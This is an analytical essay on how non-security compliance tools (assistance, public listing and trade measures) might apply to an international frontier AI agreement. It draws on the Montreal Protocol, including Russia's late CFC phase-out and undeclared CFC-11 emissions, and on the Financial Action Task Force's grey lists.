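# Non-security compliance tools and AI agreements: which fit the strategic stakes

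## Compliance tools and what makes a problem easy or hard

Governments that agree to limit a dangerous technology must also decide how to hold one another to the limits. They have done neither for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A few companies build these systems using large amounts of compute, the processing power of specialised chips, and some of these companies warn of serious harm. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, acknowledged risks in its share prospectus that include cyberattacks, biological weapons and systems escaping human control, according to The National's *AI needs more than market forces to keep it safe* (2026).

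As of late November 2026, no binding international agreement limits frontier AI, but governments have made softer commitments. In September the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to statements from both sides reported in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In November Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this understanding ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI). Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The same month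 France led a non-binding declaration on AI safety that several governments and AI companies endorsed. A Canadian law professor interviewed in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* expects it to fail because it is non-binding.

A conference on autonomous weapons in Geneva, also in November, met the same obstacle on a narrower subject. Nearly 100 of the more than 120 participating countries wanted to adopt binding rules quickly. Arms-producing states, including the United States, Israel and Russia, objected, and because every member had to agree, the conference settled for two more years of talks on rules that may be optional (Mother Jones, *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations*, 2026). Some of the objectors were pivotal states, meaning that an agreement would fail without their compliance. An AI agreement would have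 at least two pivotal states.

States have dealt with compliance for decades in regimes for ozone, money laundering, aviation safety, disease, whaling and rough diamonds, none of which relies on force. (A regime is a treaty or less formal arrangement among states, together with the rules and bodies that grow up around it.) Whether these regimes' methods could hold states to an AI agreement depends partly on the methods and partly on the problems states used them for.

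### Three families of tools

A compliance tool is any measure a regime uses to keep its parties meeting their obligations or to bring them back into compliance. The tools in these regimes fall into three types.

Facilitative measures, or assistance, help a party that is in breach by giving it money, technology, training or an agreed timetable for returning to the rules. Assistance makes most sense for incapacity, when a state lacks the laws, money or skills to do what it promised. It can also work on a state that is able to comply, if the payment is large enough to make compliance worthwhile. It also carries an implicit threat, since a donor can stop paying.

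Listing means publicly naming a state as deficient so that others change how they deal with it. The body that publishes the list need not impose any penalty itself. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets the international rules against money laundering, relies on banks and investors to read its lists and treat the named countries as riskier. If nobody with money or power reads a list, the listed state suffers little more than embarrassment.

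Trade measures restrict imports from or exports to states that break the rules or stay outside them. Unlike assistance, they can affect a state that never joined. They work only if the product crosses borders, customs officers can recognise it, and the states that dominate the trade apply the measures. A hybrid design, such as the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, combines all three families.

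All of these tools also depend on someone noticing the breach. Many regimes rely on self-reporting, which works tolerably well when parties lose little by telling the truth or when outsiders can check their reports.

### Do states break agreements because they cannot comply, or because it pays?

The choice among tools depends on why states break their promises, which scholars have disagreed about for more than thirty years. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes 1993) assumes that states have a general propensity to keep their treaties. Chayes and Chayes do not think this can be proved, because nobody knows how to count compliance. Iraq, for example, consistently respected the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia but invaded Iran and Kuwait, and it is unclear how to weigh one record against the other. The opposite assumption, that states keep their word only when it suits them, is just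 as hard to test. Chayes and Chayes prefer their own because it is more useful to people who want to improve compliance, and they give three reasons for finding it plausible. Following an existing rule saves officials from recalculating costs and benefits. States take years over a treaty and need not sign one that runs against their interests. They also negotiate carefully, which would be hard to explain if they did not expect the text to bind them.

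Chayes and Chayes argue that wilful violation is infrequent. They cite the political scientist Robert Keohane, who surveyed two hundred years of American foreign relations and found only forty theoretically interesting cases in which keeping an inconvenient commitment was seriously in doubt. They attribute most apparent breaches to unclear rules, limited capacity and the time that social and economic change takes.

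Chayes and Chayes illustrate an unclear rule with the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences. The treaty required certain radars to stand on the periphery of the national territory. The Soviet Union put some as far as four hundred kilometres from the border, where it was debatable whether they were still on the periphery. The United States did not react, and the next radar, at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, stood some seven hundred kilometres inside the border. American compliance with the treaty was also hard to judge. In the 1980s a legal unit in the Defense Department checked each missile-defence test against intricate, classified internal rules. It usually cleared the test because of design limits that the testers knew about but outsiders could not necessarily observe. Chayes and Chayes doubt that Washington would have accepted Soviet tests on such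 terms. A government that certified its own AI training runs against secret criteria would likewise be asking its rivals to trust a process they could not check.

Limited capacity matters most where a treaty regulates private conduct through the state. Any government, however poor, can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. But to cut sulphur dioxide emissions by 30 per cent, a state has to pass laws, write regulations and enforce them, because the emissions come from power stations and cars. Punishing a government that lacks the capacity to do this does not give it that capacity. Chayes and Chayes add that economic and military sanctions are costly, difficult to mobilise and of doubtful effect, and that states therefore seldom use them. They would rather judge a regime by whether overall compliance is acceptable, given what the treaty is meant to protect, than by whether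 every party obeys every rule.

In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom accept that states generally comply with treaties but dispute what follows from it. In their example, a school board member wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed the district's orchestras. She counts the mistakes at fifteen concerts at home and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, finds about the same low number in both, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. She has not noticed that the orchestras with fewer rehearsals now play easier pieces. States likewise choose which treaties to write, and they rarely spend years negotiating one they expect everyone to violate. High compliance may mean only that most treaties require modest departures from what states would have done anyway.

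They call the size of that departure the depth of cooperation, and they use a model of two states setting tariffs to argue that deeper treaties need heavier punishment. Each state charges a tariff of 100 per cent unless a treaty commits both to cut it. If either cheats, the other returns to high tariffs for a number of periods. As the agreed cut grows, each side benefits more from the treaty, but the temptation to cheat rises faster. In their worked case, a threat of only two periods of punishment can support a cut of 5 per cent, but even a threat to punish for ever supports a cut of no more than about 37 per cent. To deter cheating, the punishment must take away at least as much as the cheat could gain, whether or not it matches the harm done to others.

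The historical evidence for the model is mixed. SALT II, the American-Soviet arms treaty of 1979, required so little that it allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. In trade, enforcement grew as obligations became much more demanding. Members of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade used its sanctions only once, whereas its successor, the World Trade Organization, authorises retaliation automatically unless the offender withdraws the practice or pays compensation. But the treaties that steeply cut American and Soviet missiles at the end of the Cold War had no provisions for enforcement. Downs and colleagues answer that the Soviet system was collapsing and that the cuts may not have been as deep as they looked. That is plausible, but the argument depends heavily on guessing what states would have done without a treaty, and they concede that their measure of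 depth is crude.

Their most instructive case is oil pollution from tankers. From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited how much oil a ship could discharge at sea, and ships discharged between three and thirty times the legal amount. From 1978, the regime required tankers to carry separate tanks for ballast water. The new tanks were expensive and reduced cargo space, yet compliance was almost perfect. A port could detain or turn away a ship without the right certificate, and a day's detention cost the operator about $20,000, far more than the usual fine. An inspector can also see a tank in harbour, while a discharge in mid-ocean at night is hard to detect. Compliance improved because breaches became visible and could shut a ship out of a market, not because states had become more law-abiding.

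Later research partly supports both sides. In *Intergovernmental Institutions*, a review of research on environmental regimes, Mitchell, Underdal and colleagues accept that high compliance need not mean that a treaty changed anything. They also point to many documented cases in which states did less damage than they would have without the treaty.

### Benign and malign problems

The same tool may succeed in one place and fail in another because the problems differ. The political scientist Arild Underdal calls a problem benign when states' own interests favour the common solution, and malign when they work against it. He bases this distinction on three features.

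Incongruity is a gap between what a state gains or loses from its own action and what all states together gain or lose from it. A fishing fleet keeps all of an extra catch but bears only part of the damage to the stock, so each fleet overfishes even though all of them lose by it. Asymmetry means that states are in different positions, so what helps one hurts another. A factory town upstream has no reason of its own to clean a river that only its neighbour drinks from. Mitchell and colleagues find that negotiations go more easily where every state both causes and suffers the harm. Cleavages are cumulative when the same states oppose each other on every issue. The same side then loses throughout and has little reason to sign, whereas if the divisions differ from issue to issue, a state that loses on one can win on another, and there is something to trade.

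Edward Miles, Underdal and colleagues applied this scheme to fourteen regimes in *Environmental Regime Effectiveness* (2002). Their thesis was that the arrangement of states' interests and power makes a problem easier or harder to solve. The book presents detailed case studies, and Underdal's concluding chapter compares them all. The team deliberately chose regimes that differed in problem structure and distribution of power, and it tried to judge effectiveness after allowing for how malign each problem was. It also took account of uncertainty and what it called problem-solving capacity.

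Mitchell (2006), in *Problem Structure, Institutional Design, and the Relative Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements*, praises the attempt but raises a difficulty that applies to the whole literature. A regime may perform well because states designed it well or because they gave it an easy problem. Allowing for the problem's difficulty is not enough to separate these explanations, because the design depends on the problem. States tend to offer money and training when they think a breach comes from incapacity, write in sanctions when each party has a reason to cheat, and build careful monitoring when they cannot see what the others are doing. The problem therefore affects the outcome both directly and through the choice of tool.

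Mitchell compares the Montreal Protocol with the convention on trade in endangered species. A limited number of factories made the substances that destroy ozone, while millions of people could smuggle animals and plants. This difference made the wildlife convention harder to enforce, and it also affected which enforcement provisions states adopted and how much they let private groups help with monitoring. Crediting the Montreal Protocol's better record to better design therefore probably overstates the design's effect, because the problem was also easier. Conversely, if states reserve sanctions for the hardest cases, sanctions will look less effective than they are.

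In Mitchell's view, states facing similar problems still have real, if limited, choices about design. He proposes to study those choices by comparing agreements that address similar problems, such as the several that manage tuna fishing on the high seas. States also do not always choose the tool that a problem's structure most obviously suggests. In 1911 the states that hunted fur seals could have agreed that each would hold back if the others did. Instead, as Mitchell and colleagues recount, Russia and the United States paid Canada and Japan to stop their harvest altogether, although both already had the capacity to stop, and the treaty worked.

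Nobody can put frontier AI through a second regime to see whether the first one worked because of its design. Analysts can instead compare AI with the problems older regimes addressed, asking in each case how burdensome compliance is for the pivotal states and how easily others can see a violation.

### When cheating pays

A simple condition puts those questions together. Let g be what a state expects to gain by breaking a rule, including the cost of compliance that it avoids. Let p be the chance that others detect the breach. Let R be the reputational loss that follows detection, M the loss of markets, and A the aid that the state forfeits. Cheating pays when

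g > p × (R + M + A).

The condition follows the tariff model, in which a penalty deters only if it outweighs the gain. Better monitoring raises p, listing raises R and sometimes M, trade measures raise M, and assistance creates A, which a donor can later withdraw. The figures in this table are invented and only show how the parts interact.

| Situation | p | R | M | A | Expected loss | Deters a gain of 10? | Deters a gain of 200? |
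|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three tools in use | 0.5 | 2 | 20 | 5 | 13.5 | Yes | No |
| No loss of markets | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 3.5 | No | No |
| Detection unlikely | 0.2 | 2 | 20 | 5 | 5.4 | No | No |
| Detection certain | 1 | 2 | 20 | 5 | 27 | Yes | No |

With all three tools in use, the expected loss of 13.5 deters a state that would gain 10. It would not deter a state that would gain 200, even with perfect monitoring. With an even chance of detection, deterring that gain would require total losses of 400, and so a market loss of 393 instead of 20. Few economies depend on their partners enough to lose that much, and the partners would suffer as well.

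A penalty also deters less when it comes late. Suppose it arrives five years after the breach and the state discounts a loss by a tenth for each year of delay. The loss of 13.5 shrinks to about 8, and a gain of 10 becomes worth taking. Delay matters more when the gain is irreversible. In the tariff model, the cheat suffers because the game continues and the other side can take back what it gave. A state that used the delay to gain a lasting military or economic lead would keep it whatever happened next, and the lead might protect it from the penalty. Export bans, for example, hurt less once a country makes the product at home.

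The condition assumes that penalties follow detection, but often they do not. Japan broke the limits of the Washington Naval Treaty between the world wars. Downs and colleagues cite the historian Robert Kaufman's finding that the United States missed most of the violations and that domestic politics limited its response to the rest. If other states in the invented example imposed the trade and aid losses only half the time, the expected loss would fall from 13.5 to 7.25, and the state that would gain 10 would cheat. Governments also have a motive to keep penalties moderate. Downs and colleagues argue that in trade, leaders set penalties high enough to prevent constant cheating but low enough that they can break the rules themselves when an important industry demands protection.

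The condition applies only to defection, meaning a breach by a state that could comply and chooses not to. A government that breaches because it has no regulator capable of inspecting a data centre did not weigh g against anything, and a larger M would only punish it for being poor. It is often difficult to tell the two kinds of breach apart from outside.

### Five obligations that an AI agreement could contain

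An AI agreement could be anything from a hotline between governments to a worldwide halt to AI development, and the gain from cheating varies enormously across that range. The five possible obligations below are ordered by how much a state with frontier developers would give up, from least to most.

1. Incident notification. A state would tell the others when an AI system causes, or nearly causes, serious harm. This costs some embarrassment and perhaps some technical secrets. The American-Chinese channel for AI incidents is a step in this direction, and so is the French-led declaration, which speaks of early warning systems for serious incidents.

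2. Testing standards. Developers would test frontier systems by common methods, and governments would see to it that they did. The price is time, money and some exposure of the systems to outsiders. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reported.

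3. Chip accounting. States would declare who holds advanced AI chips, and where, and let others check. That would expose commercial plans and possibly military ones. Washington already restricts chips for its own purposes: on 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened China's access to them, including the use of overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. These are trade measures without a treaty. They preserve a lead, and China can do nothing under any agreement to earn their removal.

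4. Limits on training compute. No developer could use more than an agreed amount of processing power to train a system. Here a state begins to give up capability itself, and one that secretly exceeded the limit could pull ahead of those that kept to it.

5. A halt. All parties would stop developing systems beyond a given point. The gain from cheating is at its largest, because a single state that carried on would be advancing while its rivals stood still. The idea has some political support: in November Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. President Trump, as VOA reported, opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

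The order would be different for a country with no frontier developers. It would give up little in the short run by accepting a halt, but it might lack the specialists to comply with testing standards.

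## How the Montreal Protocol combined assistance with trade limits

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 comes closer than most treaties to the last of those obligations, a halt. It covers substances that destroy the ozone layer, which filters out ultraviolet light. The most important were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and insulating foam, and halons, used to put out fires. The original text required industrialised countries to freeze their output of CFCs and then halve it. Within five years the parties had agreed to end output of halons in 1994 and of the main CFCs at the start of 1996. Developing countries got about ten years longer.

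The parties could tighten the rules quickly because the treaty offers two ways of changing them (Werksman 1996, *Compliance and Transition*). An amendment adds new substances and binds only the states that ratify it. An adjustment speeds up the timetable for a substance already on the list and binds every party automatically after a set period. Russia had not ratified the amendments agreed at Copenhagen in 1992, but the accelerated deadlines adopted at the same meeting still bound it.

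### Why rich countries found it cheap to comply

Few companies made CFCs. The largest, the American firm DuPont, produced about a quarter of the world's supply, and it and its main rivals could expect to sell the replacements. American producers had another reason to accept a treaty, because the United States had banned most CFC aerosols in 1978 and they feared more domestic rules that would not bind their foreign competitors.

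The economist Scott Barrett reproduces the US Environmental Protection Agency's 1988 estimates in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003). The agency expected the Protocol to cost the United States $21 billion and bring it benefits worth $3,575 billion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Had the United States made the same cuts alone, it would still have gained $1,363 billion at the same cost. These estimates put a dollar value on lives many decades ahead, so the exact ratio is unreliable. But even if the agency had overstated the benefits tenfold, acting alone would still have returned more than six dollars for every dollar spent. The United States therefore had nothing to gain by cheating, which made this a benign problem for the state whose participation mattered most.

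China and India had less reason to join the protocol, and both stayed out at first. They expected to put refrigerators in hundreds of millions of homes, and people with darker skin run a lower risk of skin cancer from ultraviolet light.

### Article 4 and the Multilateral Fund

Article 4 of the Protocol bars parties from trading the controlled substances, and some products that contain them, such as refrigerators, with states outside the treaty. It also allows for a ban on goods made with the substances but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with CFC solvents. Werksman reports that the parties decided in 1993 that this ban was not yet feasible and kept it in reserve.

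Barrett argues that the trade ban made the treaty self-enforcing, meaning that each state does better by joining than by staying out once enough others have joined. Suppose, as an invented example, that a country saves 6 by staying out and continuing to use CFCs, but would lose 10 if the whole world stopped trading with it in these goods. If members make up a third of the world market, staying out costs it about 3.3, so it stays out. If they make up two thirds, staying out costs about 6.7, so it joins, which raises the cost of staying out for the next country. The tipping point is 60 per cent. The Protocol could not take effect until states accounting for at least two thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so no early member had to bear the costs of membership while the group was small.

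A threat of this kind works only if members would carry it out. Barrett thinks they would have, because if a member had kept trading with outsiders, production would have moved to them and undone the cuts it had paid for. Members' own chemical companies also had reason to want outsiders kept out of their markets. States that followed the protocol's rules without joining could be exempted from the ban. Victor (1996) reports in *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure* that by the end of 1995 the parties had examined data from 22 non-parties that wanted an exemption and accepted the data of 13.

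The trade threat was weaker against countries with large home markets, which could make and sell CFC refrigerators without exporting any. China and India joined only after the parties agreed in 1990 to set up the Multilateral Fund. Industrialised countries pay into the fund, which covers the extra cost to developing countries of giving up ozone-depleting substances, for instance by re-equipping a refrigerator factory, training technicians or paying a chemical plant to close. Four international agencies, including the World Bank, carry out the projects. A country qualifies only if it counts as developing and uses less than a set amount of these substances per person.

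The Fund began with $240 million. Donors had paid in more than $4 billion by the early 2020s, and in 2023 the parties agreed on another $965 million for 2024–2026. Victor judges that so many developing countries joined mainly because of the trade threat and the Fund together. He also warns against freely withholding the Fund's money as a punishment, because a group of countries that lost it might leave the treaty and produce the substances outside it.

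### How the non-compliance procedure works

The negotiators ran out of time to agree on what should happen to a state in breach and left the matter for later. The procedure the parties adopted in 1992 lets three actors raise a case, according to the *Non-compliance procedure* of the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's small permanent staff at the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP).

1. A state with concerns about another can put them in writing, with supporting information. The accused state has three months to reply, or longer if the circumstances require it.
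2. The Secretariat can ask a state to explain a possible breach that it notices while compiling reports. If the state does not answer or the matter drags on, the Secretariat informs the other parties.
3. A state that has tried in good faith and failed can report itself.

The case goes to the Implementation Committee, a group of ten states that the parties elect for two-year terms. The Committee can ask for more information, but it can gather evidence inside a country only at that country's invitation. It looks for an "amicable solution" and sends its recommendations to the annual Meeting of the Parties, which decides the case. States involved in a case may argue it before the Committee but may not help draft the recommendations.

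The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Indicative list of measures* sets out the Meeting's possible responses. The first is assistance, including money, technology and training. The second is a formal caution, and the third is suspension of rights under the treaty, such as the right to trade as a member or to draw on the Fund.

For its first five years the Committee dealt mostly with missing data. In 1993 it invited nine states to explain why they had never reported their baseline, the past level of consumption against which the treaty measures cuts. Six came, and five of the nine brought their figures or sent them shortly before the meeting. Embarrassment was enough where the figures were easy to produce. Mauritania held out longer, but sent its figures within days after the Committee recommended withdrawing its status as a developing-country party, and with it the Fund's money.

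The Committee did much less about the quality of data. Victor found that neither it nor the Secretariat had ever formally questioned the accuracy of a state's figures, although the Committee had the authority to do so. In 1995 about half the parties had still not reported their annual data for 1993. Victor attributed the mild procedure partly to the strict treaty, because governments that doubted they could meet the phase-out did not want a strong committee judging them. The United States also became less supportive of a tough procedure because it did not want to be found in breach over its payments to the Fund.

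### Russia misses the deadline

The Soviet Union joined the Montreal Protocol in 1988 as an industrialised country, and Russia inherited its obligations. According to the World Bank's *Implementation Completion Report* (2004), Russia accounted for about 7 per cent of the world's use of ozone-depleting substances and 10 per cent of their production in 1992. It also supplied most of its neighbours. Russia was officially too rich, and used too much of the substances, to qualify for help from the Multilateral Fund. Instead it owed the Fund money, and by April 1996 it was $54 million behind on its payments.

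Russia warned the other parties in October 1994 that it might miss the 1996 deadline. In May 1995 it joined Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland and Ukraine in a statement asking for relief, and it sought five extra years. The governments meant to take the request directly to the Meeting of the Parties, but the Implementation Committee treated the statement as a self-report under the third route, although Russia had not called it one. Russia and Bulgaria were then both members of the Committee and attended the August meeting that considered the matter (UNEP Ozone Secretariat, *Report of the Implementation Committee*, 1995).

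Russia admitted that it had kept within its limits so far only because its economy had collapsed. The government had done little to change how industry worked. According to Werksman, Russia also offered two legal excuses, that the Soviet Union, not Russia, had signed the original treaty and that the Union's collapse was beyond anyone's control. The first was weak, because Russia itself had ratified the stricter London amendments in January 1992. Russia's complaint about money was stronger, since it was expected to subsidise Brazil, which was richer by some measures. The Committee did not rule on any of these arguments and asked Russia for data and a plan.

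In December 1995 the Meeting of the Parties refused to extend the deadline. UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision VII/18* combined an offer with restrictions:

- The parties recommended international aid for Russia's phase-out, but if questions arose about its reports or actions, payment would depend on settling them with the Committee.
- Russia had to report every year on its progress and its trade in the substances.
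- It could go on exporting to industrialised parties among the former Soviet republics, including Belarus and Ukraine, provided that nobody there sold the goods on.

The third point implied a ban on exports to other industrialised countries but left it unclear whether exports to developing countries were allowed. Russia hoped to earn foreign currency from the trade, and some of the developing countries that pressed for tighter limits were competing for the same customers. Russia protested that the parties had chosen the harshest measure first, and it demanded a vote. Although the procedure was designed to avoid confrontation, the chair declared the decision adopted "by consensus" without a vote and put Russia's objection on record.

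The other four countries posed smaller problems. Poland and Bulgaria thought they might comply during 1996. Belarus and Ukraine, which made none of the substances, agreed to stop exporting them.

The money came from the Global Environment Facility, a fund separate from the Protocol that helps countries pay for environmental projects. It released its grants in stages and asked for the Committee's view before each further release. At first the money went to factories that used CFCs. The World Bank, which ran the programme, later recognised that these factories had little reason to switch while Russian plants sold cheap CFCs, and that the plants would keep selling unless someone paid them to stop. Russia's output of ozone-depleting substances, weighted by the harm each does to ozone, rose from about 14,200 tonnes in 1998 to 29,000 in 2000. Russia missed the benchmarks in its agreed phase-out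 plan for both 1999 and 2000, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XIII/17*.

Ten governments and the Facility put together $26.2 million to close Russia's plants, most of it to compensate the seven companies that made the ozone-depleting substances. Russia had 47 per cent of the world's idle or active capacity to make them, according to edie's *West to pay Russia to close down ozone depleting plants*. The companies received the money only after inspectors confirmed the closures, and the World Bank was to monitor the sites for five more years, as edie's *Russia ends production of ozone depleting substances* reported. CFC production stopped on 20 December 2000, and data for 2001 confirmed that production and consumption of the main substances had ended.

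Russia finished almost exactly five years late, matching the extension it had requested and the parties had refused, but it spent those years under review with its aid at risk. Foreign donors spent about $70 million, counting the shared contribution once, and Russian companies added $24 million. The World Bank put the cost of the plant closures at 90 cents per kilogram of annual production. It rated the Russian government's performance unsatisfactory, partly because the government had put no money into the programme.

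The aid did not cause all of the reduction. The parties' technical panel thought that doing nothing might have ended consumption sooner by driving the companies out of business, with the loss of thousands of jobs. Much of the Russian refrigerator industry collapsed before the grants could reach it. The donors paid for an orderly phase-out that kept some factories open, and for the permanent closure of plants that could otherwise have restarted. Nobody could check Russia's figures independently at the time, and smugglers were moving large quantities of CFCs into western Europe.

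### The CFC-11 that nobody reported

False or incomplete figures became a more serious problem two decades later. CFC-11 was the standard gas for blowing foam. Developing countries had to stop making it by 2010, and the parties reported that world production was close to zero after 2006. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018), by Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues, showed that someone was still making the gas.

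Scientists can estimate CFC-11 emissions from atmospheric measurements because the gas has no natural source and mixes through the whole atmosphere, and because sunlight high up destroys it at a known rate, roughly a fiftieth of the stock each year. The yearly change in the stock equals emissions minus destruction. In round numbers for the early 2010s, destruction removed about 100,000 tonnes a year while the stock fell by only about 45,000, so about 55,000 tonnes a year must still have been entering the air. Most of that was old gas leaking from foam in buildings and refrigerators, and this leakage should have declined slowly. But after 2012, concentrations fell only about half as fast as before. After allowing for changes in air circulation, Montzka and colleagues estimated that emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes a year, or about a quarter. The difference in concentration between the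 northern and southern hemispheres had also widened, which suggested a northern source, and samples from Hawaii suggested that it was in eastern Asia.

In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (2019), Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced part of the global increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Stations on the Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma record spikes in CFC-11 when the wind blows from industrial areas, and the team ran weather models backwards to find the source. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 (± 3,000) tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, which accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase. The rest may have come from anywhere without a station downwind.

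National reports missed the CFC-11 because they add up what licensed producers and traders declare, so China's government could have reported honestly and still been wrong. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, contacted Chinese foam makers in 2018, and eighteen companies in ten provinces acknowledged using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternative. Years earlier, the Multilateral Fund had agreed to pay China $150 million to close its registered CFC plants, but the new production took place in unregistered ones.

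Chinese officials questioned whether their country could account for so much of the rise, but also ordered nationwide inspections, shut illegal plants, prosecuted some operators and expanded their own monitoring. The parties discussed the case at length without formally declaring China in breach. Montzka and colleagues reported in 2021 that global emissions fell by 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, and a companion study found that eastern China's emissions had returned to their pre-2013 level.

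The monitoring still has gaps. Luke Western and colleagues found in 2023 that emissions of five less common CFCs had risen between 2010 and 2020. Three can escape during the manufacture of other chemicals, which the Protocol permits, but the team could not identify the source of the other two. Meanwhile, the formal procedure is still used for smaller cases. In 2025 Israel reported that it had exceeded its 1.6-tonne limit on HCFCs, substitutes for CFCs that are less damaging to the ozone layer, by 4.33 tonnes, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *List of implementation committee recommendations*.

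### How much the tools explain

Mitchell's warning about crediting design for an easy problem applies most to the United States and other rich countries. The ease of the problem explains nearly all of their compliance, since most of them phased out the main substances faster than the treaty required, and the tools had little effect. The tools mattered where the problem was harder. Without the Fund, China and India would probably have joined later or not at all, and without Article 4, smaller countries could have supplied the markets that members were leaving. Russia received money for what it could not or would not pay for itself, and the conditions attached to that money kept it reporting.

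The easy problem also made the tools affordable. Donors expected such large benefits that they could pay the bill for poorer countries and still gain far more than they spent, and $26.2 million was enough to buy out nearly half the world's capacity to make the substances. A trade ban was credible because members' own industries profited from it. Members also never had to hold a pivotal state to a promise it badly wanted to break. Russia wanted time and money but never rejected the goal.

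The CFC-11 case came closest to a hidden violation, and it was exposed largely because the gas could be measured in the atmosphere by scientists whose stations were outside the Protocol's compliance system. Their measurements raised p, the chance of detection in the earlier condition, which self-reporting had left near zero. Once the evidence was public, China's government had little reason to protect a few foam makers and gave up little by stopping them. Had the gas served a purpose the government valued, the same measurements would have revealed the emissions without giving it much reason to end them.

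## How the Financial Action Task Force uses public lists

Unlike the Montreal Protocol, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) has no money to offer or trade ban to threaten, so it depends on how banks and investors react to its lists. Its rules cover money laundering (disguising criminal proceeds) and the financing of terrorism and weapons of mass destruction.

The G7 group of rich democracies set up FATF in 1989 with the European Commission and eight other countries. It operates without a treaty. Governments agree on 40 recommendations, make a political commitment to follow them, and write them into their own laws. FATF has 38 member countries and territories, including the United States, China, India and Russia, whose membership is suspended (FATF 2026). Nine regional bodies extend the same rules to most of the rest of the world, bringing the total to more than 200 jurisdictions.

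### From a poor evaluation to the grey list

Members evaluate one another and give each country two sets of marks, as Legal 500's *A Passing Grade With Homework* (2026) explains. Technical compliance marks show whether a country has the laws, institutions and powers that the recommendations call for, and effectiveness marks show whether these work. To judge effectiveness, assessors rate eleven outcomes as high, substantial, moderate or low, including whether supervisors catch careless banks, police can find out who owns a company, and courts convict launderers. Effectiveness marks are much harder to earn than technical compliance marks, because a government can copy a model law in a month.

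The path from an evaluation to a list and off it again has six steps.

1. A team of about five experts from other members studies the country's documents and then visits, usually for two weeks. Canada's visit in November 2025 took three weeks, with over 80 sessions and about 700 interviewees, according to McCarthy Tétrault's *Canada's AML Report Card* (2026).
2. At least 27 weeks later the plenary, the meeting of all members, discusses the team's report. It has the last word on the ratings.
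3. The country reports back on its weak points. Countries with more serious gaps go into "enhanced" follow-up, which means closer scrutiny and more frequent reports.
4. A country with very poor ratings goes to a review group. It usually gets about a year to improve before the plenary considers listing it.
5. If it has not improved enough but promises to, it joins the grey list, officially "jurisdictions under increased monitoring", and accepts an action plan with deadlines. If its failings are grave and it does not cooperate, it can join the black list. FATF then asks all countries to make their banks take extra care with it and, in the worst cases, to apply countermeasures such as refusing to let its banks open branches.
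6. Once a grey-listed country has finished its plan, FATF sends a team to see whether the reforms are in use and likely to last. The plenary then decides whether to remove it.

FATF updates its grey and black lists in February, June and October. In February 2026 the grey list had 22 names, after FATF added Kuwait and Papua New Guinea. Business Standard's *FATF adds Kuwait, Papua New Guinea to increased monitoring list* (2026) lists all 22. In June FATF added Iraq and Bosnia and Herzegovina and removed Algeria and Namibia, according to the U.S. Treasury (2026). On 30 October it removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco and added no countries, leaving 18. None of the 18 is a FATF member in its own right. Iran, North Korea and Myanmar make up the black list.

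FATF membership does not protect a country from listing. South Africa, a member, was on the grey list from February 2023 to October 2025. It left with Burkina Faso, Mozambique and Nigeria (Digital Policy Alert, *FATF released updated list of jurisdictions under increased monitoring*, 2025).

### Why a list without legal force costs money

Grey-listing a country does not oblige an American bank to do anything. According to the National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026), the bank's duties come from American law, which requires it to weigh the risks of each customer and each foreign bank it deals with, including whether a FATF list is relevant to those risks.

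The list still changes what banks do, partly because of how they process payments. According to *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, a study for the Inter-American Development Bank (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), many large banks keep country-risk ratings in their payment software and typically update them when FATF publishes its list. The software may then stop a payment from a newly listed country and send it to a staff member to check. This makes the payment slower and more expensive, even though no one has banned it.

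Suppose a New York bank earns $200,000 a year from handling dollar payments for a bank in a small listed country. If the extra checks cost $300,000, it will close the account without having judged whether the small bank launders money. Other banks with the same revenue and costs will do the same.

Banks are cautious because mistakes are expensive. TD Bank handled more than $400 million for a laundering network without reporting the suspicious transactions in time, and it paid about $3.1 billion in American penalties, according to ABC Color's *El GAFI alerta de deficiencias contra el blanqueo en Estados Unidos* (2026). The markets that carry out FATF's penalty therefore react to its list in part because strong states fine banks that take risks with dirty money.

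The political scientist Julia Morse calls this market enforcement. In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, Morse (2019) argues that a public rating can change policy when the organisation that issues it is a credible judge and the countries it rates compete for capital. Banks in the listed country then lose foreign business and press their government to pass the laws FATF wants. Morse tested the argument on laws that make it a crime to finance terrorism, and found that listing made states more likely to adopt them.

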